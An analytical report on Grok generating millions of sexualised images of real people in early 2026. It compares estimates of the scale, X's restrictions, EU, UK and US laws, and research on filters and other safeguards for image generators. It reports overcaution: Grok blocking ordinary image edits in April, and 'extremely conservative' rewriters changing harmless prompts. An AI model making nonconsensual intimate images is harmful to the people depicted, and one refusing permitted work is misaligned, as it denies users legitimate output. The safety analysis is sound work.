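Requests to Grok surged after Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women in real photographs or put them in bikinis.

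The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the pictures, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, based its count on a random sample of 20,000, as detailed in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The research group AI Forensics compared two periods in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), tracked the account for 24 hours.

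| Count | Period | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec to 8 Jan | sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | people in minimal attire | about half |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 Jan | people in minimal attire | below 10% |
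| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early Jan | sexually suggestive or nudifying images | about 6,700 an hour |

The counts are fairly close in scale. The Times's 1.8 million works out at about 8,300 an hour, compared with Oh's 6,700. Chance can't explain the gap between 41% and 65%, because a random sample of 20,000 is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and it classed any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

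The Times called its estimate of 1.8 million conservative, and it may be too low partly because of the model that judged whether pictures were sexual. That model was probably OpenAI's classifier, since the article links to OpenAI's moderation guide. The classifier caught only 30% of the explicit pictures in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. The Times was looking for a wider range of pictures and may have used a different threshold, so we can't use that figure to correct the count. But if the classifier missed more sexual pictures than it wrongly flagged, 1.8 million is too low.

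None of these figures is a miss rate, because the requests that Grok refused left no pictures on X to count. Calculating a miss rate would also require a clear rule for which images count as sexualised. The CCDH's definition includes ordinary swimwear advertisements, while *InGuard* labels ordinary swimwear as benign.

A picture of a woman in a bikini can be harmless in a shop's catalogue but abusive if a stranger made it from her holiday photograph. An image filter that checked only for nudity would have passed many of the January pictures even if it worked as designed. To stop them, X needed a rule about editing photographs of real people and a check that received both the original photograph and the request.

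### What X changed, and what happened next

On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users. This reduced the number of pictures but did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Ajder, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026), called the limit "a blunt instrument" and pointed out that paying users could still make the same pictures.

Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced measures on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing real people. X's statement specified edits that put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and the rule applied to paying users too. According to TechSpot, X also said it would block all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such pictures are illegal, including the UK.

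In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal attire fell from half to under 10%. If the number of other pictures had stayed the same, Grok would have been making at least 89% fewer pictures of people in minimal attire. But the second sample is from 13 and 14 January, so most or all of the drop came before X's announcement. X may have tightened its filters earlier without saying so, the paying users may have wanted different pictures, or people may have lost interest, but the published shares don't show which.

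A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in somewhat less revealing swimwear and sportswear. The change did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which still let people make sexual pictures in private. AI Forensics found that these pictures could include full nudity.

Later reports show that misses continued. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit pictures still on the platform in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised pictures even when users stated in their requests that the people shown had not consented, so a filter did not have to infer the lack of consent. Neither report gives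 a rate that would show how much the filters had improved since January.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 30 April that Grok had begun to block almost every attempt to edit an existing AI-generated picture, including minor changes and edits to pictures of fully clothed people. Some affected users were paying $30 for three months of access, largely for the image tools. One user only wanted to keep a character's appearance the same between scenes. Many assumed that the company had quietly tightened its rules. A day later, some edits, including sexual ones, worked again, but the filters still blocked edits requested through chat.

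There is little evidence that Grok's blocks on harmless pictures reflect the trade-off, with the company lowering its threshold under pressure. The complaints came more than three months after the January restrictions, and some users blamed a bug in a new feature. A screenshot of a supposed support message backed up that explanation, though PiunikaWeb doubted that it was genuine. The pattern of blocks also fits a fault or a blanket rule better than a lower threshold. Lowering a threshold should block the most suggestive pictures first and fully clothed characters among the last. Grok's filters blocked both kinds of edit while still letting people generate new pictures.

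It is also unclear whether X moved a threshold in January. The measures it announced changed who could make pictures, which pictures the rules forbade, and in which countries. Each of these changes can increase wrongful blocks even if the filter's scores stay the same. For example, a swimwear brand that used Grok to edit photographs of its own models, with their agreement, would have lost that use on 14 January. A count of over-refusals would leave out this loss because the refusal is correct under the new rule.

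### How the law changes the cost of each error

A service that considers only its own losses will underestimate the harm from explicit images its filter misses, because most of that harm falls on the people pictured. A fine increases the service's own losses from these images.

A European Union ban on AI nudification apps took effect under the AI Act on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

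A general-purpose image generator can stay on the EU market if it has adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. How much detection is adequate remains unsettled. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

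Much of what a sexual-content filter blocks falls outside the wording of the ban. Anatomical diagrams and painted nudes of imaginary people don't show an identifiable person, and editing a picture to remove a hijab doesn't expose an intimate part in the usual sense. It is less clear whether the ban covers editing a picture of a real woman to put her in a bikini, the kind of edit that caused much of the outcry over Grok. A provider that responds to the ban by tightening its whole sexual-content filter will block many pictures that the law permits.

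Consent is harder to handle because a picture doesn't show it. If a provider can't check consent, the safest policy is to refuse every intimate picture of anyone who looks real, even if that person has agreed to it.

In the UK, the main duties come from the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January and sets out the relevant duties in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Services on which users share content must take "proportionate measures" to keep people from encountering intimate image abuse, and must remove it swiftly once they know about it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content. It has not yet made a finding.

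These duties mainly concern what users encounter on a platform, so they affect a public Grok account more than a private image tool. Ofcom said the law limited what it could do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. That may help explain why X restricted the public account first, although embarrassment would have had the same effect. The government also planned to ban nudification tools, and Burton asked in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* whether such a ban would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok.

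In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't directly require image generators to have filters.

Laws may also change where people take their requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared a forum's board for adult requests with a weighted combination of other boards. After the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, the board received about 3,294 more posts than the comparison predicted. In a hand-labelled sample, 86% of posts asked for sexual images of people who hadn't agreed to them. The evidence that the Act caused the rise is weak (p = 0.10), but there is no sign of a fall.

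Enforcement is also uneven. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it already had, under which the Commission was already investigating Grok. If nudification sites ignore the ban, it may mainly affect companies that already run filters, and the permitted requests those filters block.

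The size of that effect depends on the filter. Under the cost rule, a service should block at a lower probability when misses become more costly. Suppose that 1% of requests in the bell-curve model are forbidden and the law raises the cost of a miss from 99 to 396 times that of a wrongful block. If the filter's averages are 2 standard deviations apart, the service should lower its threshold until misses fall from 16% to about 5% of forbidden requests, which raises wrongful blocks from 16% to 38% of permitted requests. If the averages are 4 standard deviations apart, misses fall from 2.3% to 1%, and wrongful blocks rise only from 2.3% to 5%. A heavier penalty therefore also makes a better filter more valuable.

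Regulators base fines on whether a company's safeguards are adequate or proportionate, rather than fining it for each explicit image its filters miss. A company with good safeguards may therefore pay nothing when an occasional image gets through. This gives companies more reason to document their filters' recall than to measure how many harmless requests those filters block.

Section 22 of the UK Act, which Ofcom lists among the relevant provisions in the X case, does require services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. This duty is much weaker than the duty to prevent illegal content. It also concerns services where users share material with one another, so it probably does little for a clothing shop when a private image generator refuses its swimwear picture. The text of the EU ban that Jarovsky quotes sets no penalty for such a refusal,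 so the shop's practical remedy is to switch to another generator.

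## Experiments with remedies other than retuning

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a service that wants fewer of both has to change something else. Developers and researchers have tried removing explicit pictures from the training data, altering the generator, rewriting the user's request, and checking parts of a picture or a half-finished one. Most of these remedies have a strength setting that works much like a threshold, so the important comparison is how much each one worsens results for benign prompts for a given drop in missed explicit images.

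Researchers usually measure that side effect with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They generate a picture for each caption and calculate a CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between caption and picture multiplied by 100. Scores from different studies aren't comparable, since unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 24.56 in one study below and 26.56 in another. Few COCO captions concern lingerie, anatomy or life drawing, so a remedy could spoil most pictures of these subjects and barely lower the average score.

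### Filtering the training data

A generator trained on few explicit pictures should produce few of them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company tried this in 2022. It trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set their thresholds to catch nearly all of them, reasoning that a developer can add missing pictures later but can't easily remove what a model has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the hundreds of millions of pictures in the training set. Most of the removed pictures, millions in total, broke no rule (a precision below 50%).

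OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered pictures and one on unfiltered pictures. The filtered version produced less explicit content. But when asked for a chief executive, it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version drew mostly men. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the collection may have shown women in more sexualized settings than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

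The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A separate classifier estimated the probability P that a picture came from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one, and the picture's weight was P / (1 − P). If P is 80%, pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered collection, so each remaining one counts four times. With these weights, both words were within 1% of their original frequency.

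Reweighting can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely. If a filter removed every picture of a bikini but kept pictures of one-piece swimsuits, reweighting would train the generator more on one-piece swimsuits, but the generator still wouldn't learn to draw a bikini.

Stability AI ran into a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022. A classifier estimated how likely each training picture was to be unsafe, and the company removed those scoring above 0.1, a cut-off its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes as "conservative". Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that this removed so many pictures of people that users had trouble generating people. For version 2.1, the company continued training with the cut-off raised to 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

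If the classifier's scores were true probabilities, a cut-off of 0.1 would suit a developer who thinks keeping an explicit picture is 9 times as bad as losing a permitted one, while a cut-off of 0.98 would suit one who thinks losing a permitted picture is 49 times as bad as keeping an explicit one. Stability AI probably didn't intend to reverse its priorities this way, and the scores may not be true probabilities. Still, the company fixed its false positives by retuning a threshold, though at an earlier stage.

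Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared version 2.1 with version 1.4 in *PromptSafe*. On sexual prompts, an automatic checker judged 48.8% of version 2.1's pictures unsafe, compared with 72.6% of version 1.4's. On benign captions, the CLIP score was 26.07 for version 2.1 and 26.56 for version 1.4. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, so the filtering may not fully explain either difference.

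### Changing what the generator draws

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and, over about 50 steps, repeatedly predicts the noise in the picture and removes some of it. Concept erasure retrains the generator so that its predictions no longer lead towards a given concept, such as nudity. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a well-known version. Safety guidance pushes the picture away from unsafe content at each step, without changing the generator's weights. Schramowski and colleagues' Safe Latent Diffusion works this way and can be set to four strengths.

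Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own in *Disciplined Diffusion*. They used 931 nudity-related prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and used NudeNet to count the exposed body parts. The table shows how much each method reduced that count, along with its CLIP score on COCO captions.

| Method | Reduction in exposed body parts | Benign CLIP score |
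|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 0% | 24.56 |
| Safety guidance, weak | 12.1% | 24.57 |
| Safety guidance, medium | 44.7% | 24.17 |
| Safety guidance, strong | 71.1% | 23.57 |
| Safety guidance, maximum | 82.6% | 23.03 |
| Concept erasure (ESD) | 63.9% | 23.97 |
| Disciplined Diffusion | 96.7% | 24.45 |

Stronger guidance removes more nudity but makes benign images match their captions less closely, and concept erasure has nearly the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the features that nude and clothed people share. A generator that can no longer draw bare skin properly may also draw faces and arms worse.

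Disciplined Diffusion tries to avoid this drawback by changing only part of the picture, and only when the prompt looks risky. It compares the prompt's embedding with the nearest stored examples of harmful and benign prompts. If the prompt seems harmful, the system makes a provisional picture and divides it into patches. It disturbs one patch at a time and measures how far the picture's similarity to the harmful concept falls. Then it blurs the patches that caused the largest drops and returns the rest unchanged.

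A percentage reduction measured with NudeNet can be accurate even though NudeNet misses many explicit pictures. If it misses 30% of body parts both before and after the treatment, the percentage is the same as if it had missed none. But the percentage is wrong if the treatment changes how easily NudeNet can recognise a body part. Blurring may do this, because NudeNet could miss a lightly blurred nude that is still obvious to a person.

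Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 14% to 20% of the treated pictures as harmful at the researchers' chosen setting, depending on the collection of prompts. The checker may be overcounting, since a thoroughly blurred nude can still resemble the overall concept of nudity. People would have to look at the pictures to determine which detector is more accurate.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. For the same system and the same adversarial prompts, one table gives a 99.5% reduction in nudity and another gives 92.8%, which would leave about fourteen times as much nudity. A variant that blocked every flagged prompt reduced nudity by 74.5%, although it should have removed nearly all of it, since the system flagged about 99% of the prompts.

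The researchers don't report how many benign prompts the system flags. The CLIP score drops only slightly, from 24.56 to 24.45, which shows that the system leaves most everyday pictures alone. But the score doesn't measure how often a swimwear seller would get a picture with a blurred torso.

PromptSafe, built by Jing and colleagues, adds a learned list of numbers to the embedding of the user's prompt. It doesn't change the generator's weights or edit the finished picture. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4o write safe versions of 572 unsafe prompts, then adjusted the numbers until the generator treated each unsafe prompt much like its safe version. A small classifier, called the gate, scores each prompt's risk from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the added numbers by that score, so a prompt that scores 0 passes unchanged.

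On sexual prompts, PromptSafe cut the share of unsafe pictures from 72.6% to 2.0%, while the CLIP score on benign prompts fell only from 26.56 to 26.30. Maximum safety guidance left 44.8% of pictures unsafe, with a benign score of 24.79, and a concept-erasure method called UCE left 13.9% unsafe, with a score of 25.23. The percentages are consistent with a test of 201 pictures, 4 of which were unsafe with PromptSafe. With a sample that small, PromptSafe's true rate on similar prompts could be from about 0.5% to 5%.

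Jing and colleagues used the MultiHeaded filter to classify the test pictures. It had an F1 score of 0.82 on AI-generated sexual pictures in UnsafeBench. They had also used it to screen the training pairs, keeping a safe rewrite only if the resulting picture passed the filter. If the filter misses some kind of explicit picture, PromptSafe may have learned to produce that kind, and the test would count it as safe. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 2.0%.

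The gate is itself a prompt filter, and it wrongly treated about 7% of benign prompts as harmful. Those prompts still produce a picture, but with the safety numbers at or near full strength. In a test without the gate, where every prompt got full strength, the benign score was 22.55, about 4 points below the unmodified generator's. If 7% of prompts lost 4 points and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by 0.28, close to the 0.26 that the researchers measured. The small average loss may therefore come from a large loss on about one benign prompt in fourteen.

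PromptSafe also has a strength setting, which controls how much weight training gives to safety. As with a threshold, removing the last few unsafe pictures lowers the benign score the most. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the share of unsafe pictures from 66.5% to 15.0% and lowered the benign score by 0.37, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share from 6.0% to 1.0% and lowered the score by 3.89.

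Methods that change the generator are now hard to tell apart on the usual nudity tests. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) ran NudeNet on images from 4,703 prompts and counted 646 exposed body parts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, between 18 and 23 for other recent methods, and 15 for its own. The small differences among the recent methods could be chance, and some of the 15 may be NudeNet's false positives. There is more room for improvement on benign prompts, and according to the same paper, such strict suppression may affect related content.

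### Rewriting the request

A service can also rewrite the prompt instead of changing the generator. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite OVERT's benign prompts from the text alone, about a third of the rewrites lost their original meaning. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that also takes the generated image as input. After each attempt, the model either keeps the image or rewrites the prompt for another try, for up to three rounds.

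They tested it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 50 prompts in each of six categories of harm. The table shows the share of final pictures judged inappropriate, a score for how well they matched the original request, and how often the model kept a picture.

| Model and rounds allowed | Judged inappropriate | Match with request | Kept a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 1 round | 0.18 | 0.233 | 8% |
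| Smaller model, 2 rounds | 0.15 | 0.219 | 12% |
| Smaller model, 3 rounds | 0.13 | 0.212 | 15% |
| Larger model, 1 round | 0.19 | 0.245 | 37% |
| Larger model, 2 rounds | 0.17 | 0.240 | 78% |
| Larger model, 3 rounds | 0.16 | 0.239 | 89% |

Without rewriting, the share of pictures judged inappropriate was 0.49. More rounds of rewriting made the pictures safer but less like what the user had asked for. Some of that loss is intended, since a safe picture can't fully match a forbidden request. But the larger model lost much less. After three rounds, its pictures were almost as safe as the smaller model's after two, and they matched the requests far better. A better rewriter improves the trade-off, while extra rounds mostly make pictures safer but less faithful to the request, and take more computing time.

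For sexual prompts alone, the share of pictures judged inappropriate fell from 0.63 to 0.22 after one round with the smaller model and to 0.17 after three. A picture counted as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it, so some of the 0.17 may be false positives. The count also likely misses some inappropriate pictures, because Jeon and colleagues rewarded the model during training for low Q16 scores, and it may have learned to produce pictures that score low without being safe.

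This test included no benign prompts, but it still showed a lot of unnecessary rewriting. The detectors passed 51% of the original pictures, while the smaller model kept only 8% in the first round. At least 43% of the prompts were therefore rewritten even though the detectors had found nothing wrong with the first picture. For the larger model, the figure is at least 14%. A few of these rewrites may have been justified, because the detectors miss some violations. One likely cause of the unnecessary rewriting is the training data, for which the researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as an "extremely conservative" safety model.

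A developer can reduce unnecessary rewriting by raising the model's training reward for keeping a picture. The model then learns to rewrite only when the expected improvement exceeds that reward, so the reward acts as another threshold.

Rewriting can be combined with changes to the generator. With concept erasure alone, 27% of the pictures for sexual prompts were judged inappropriate, and adding three rounds of rewriting reduced that to 12%. Combinations don't always help. When Zhang and colleagues added maximum safety guidance to Disciplined Diffusion, the reduction in nudity on one collection fell from 99.5% to 98.2%, and the CLIP score for benign prompts fell from 24.45 to 23.47.

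### Checking regions and half-finished pictures

Rando and colleagues proposed checking parts of a picture separately to counter prompt dilution. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea, using an add-on that works while Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates an image. The add-on estimates how strongly each region resembles learned examples of unsafe content. In risky regions, it weakens the influence of the user's words and substitutes a safer version of them.

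With the regional method, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images from I2P prompts fell from 586 to 55. The CLIP score on COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes, fell from 31.53 to 31.30. UCE, which changes the whole generator, had almost the same CLIP score (31.29) but left 182 exposed body parts, more than three times as many.

The comparison depends somewhat on how quality is measured. Leaving aside its nudity results, MACE, another erasure method, had the lowest CLIP score in the test, 29.41, but the best score on FID, which measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. Its pictures looked realistic but matched their captions poorly. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their add-on marks a region in a harmless picture.

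Other filters examine the generator's internal state partway through making a picture, so they can respond to that picture as it forms. A prompt filter must either block or allow every picture from a given prompt, even when only some would be unsafe. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports that 90% of its risky prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten tries, but only 54% of all the pictures were unsafe.

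Wukong checks the image generator's internal state at the tenth step of generation against seven categories of harm. On I2P prompts it had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.82 for OpenAI's moderation model, which checked the prompt text. On three collections of adversarial prompts its AUC was 0.83 to 0.92, against 0.58 to 0.65 for OpenAI's model. An AI model supplied most of the labels, and people checked only about a tenth of the pictures. Wukong was compared only with prompt filters, so the results don't show whether it is better than an ordinary image filter.

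In *FlowGuard*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on nine generators, using labels from people. The filter turns the unfinished data at step 20 of 50 into a rough picture, smooths out some of the noise and classifies the result. Recall was 88% to 94% on the five generators used in training and 65% to 87% on the other four, so a service that switches generators may need to retrain the filter.

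The researchers don't give a false-positive rate, but their published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it ranged from about 8% to 28% of permitted pictures, depending on the generator. The prompts all came from a collection of risky ones, so false positives should be rarer for everyday pictures, but these rates are high for a filter meant to run on every request. InGuard, which also works on the generator's internal state, blocked or visibly altered fewer than 5% of the benign prompts in its own test.

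Stopping early saves computing time but makes the filter less accurate, because it has to judge an unfinished picture. Yang and colleagues found that their filter's F1 score was about 0.75 on the earliest pictures they tested and 0.95 on finished ones. Stopping at step 20 saves 60% of the drawing steps, but only for blocked requests. If a service blocks 3% of requests, it saves less than 2% of its drawing steps overall, which is a small benefit for the lost accuracy.

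A developer can also use the internal state to train the generator instead of blocking its pictures. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small probe estimates during training how unsafe a half-finished picture will be, and the generator learns from that estimate. The probe learns from the combined scores of two existing safety checkers, so the generator can learn a mistake that both checkers make.

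### The remedies compared

The table gives the main result for each remedy, using sexual content alone where the study reports it. CLIP scores are for benign captions.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on misses | Effect on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | Pictures the generator learns from | Unsafe pictures 48.8%, against 72.6% for version 1.4 | CLIP score 26.07, against 26.56; the stricter 2.0 filter removed many pictures of people |
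| Concept erasure (ESD) | Generator's weights | 64% fewer exposed body parts | CLIP score 24.56 to 23.97 |
| Safety guidance, maximum | Each drawing step | 83% fewer exposed body parts | CLIP score 24.56 to 23.03 |
| Disciplined Diffusion | Risky patches of the picture | 97% fewer exposed body parts | CLIP score 24.56 to 24.45; share of benign prompts flagged unknown |
| PromptSafe | Embedding of the prompt | Unsafe pictures 72.6% to 2.0% | CLIP score 26.56 to 26.30; gate misjudges about 7% |
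| Iterative Prompt Refinement, smaller model, 3 rounds | Wording of the prompt | Inappropriate pictures 63% to 17% | Not tested; many unnecessary rewrites |
| SafeCtrl | Risky regions during drawing | 91% fewer exposed body parts | CLIP score 31.53 to 31.30 |
| FlowGuard | Stage at which the filter checks | Recall 65% to 94%, all harms | Wrongly flags about 8% to 28% of permitted pictures |

Readers can't use the table to rank the remedies, because results for the same method vary widely between studies. Maximum safety guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut nudity by 83% in Zhang and colleagues' count of body parts. Jeon and colleagues found 52% fewer inappropriate pictures for sexual prompts, and Jing and colleagues found 38% fewer unsafe ones. The three teams used different detectors and prompt selections, and they counted different things. A method that covers two of three exposed body parts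 in every picture removes 67% of the body parts but may not make any picture acceptable.
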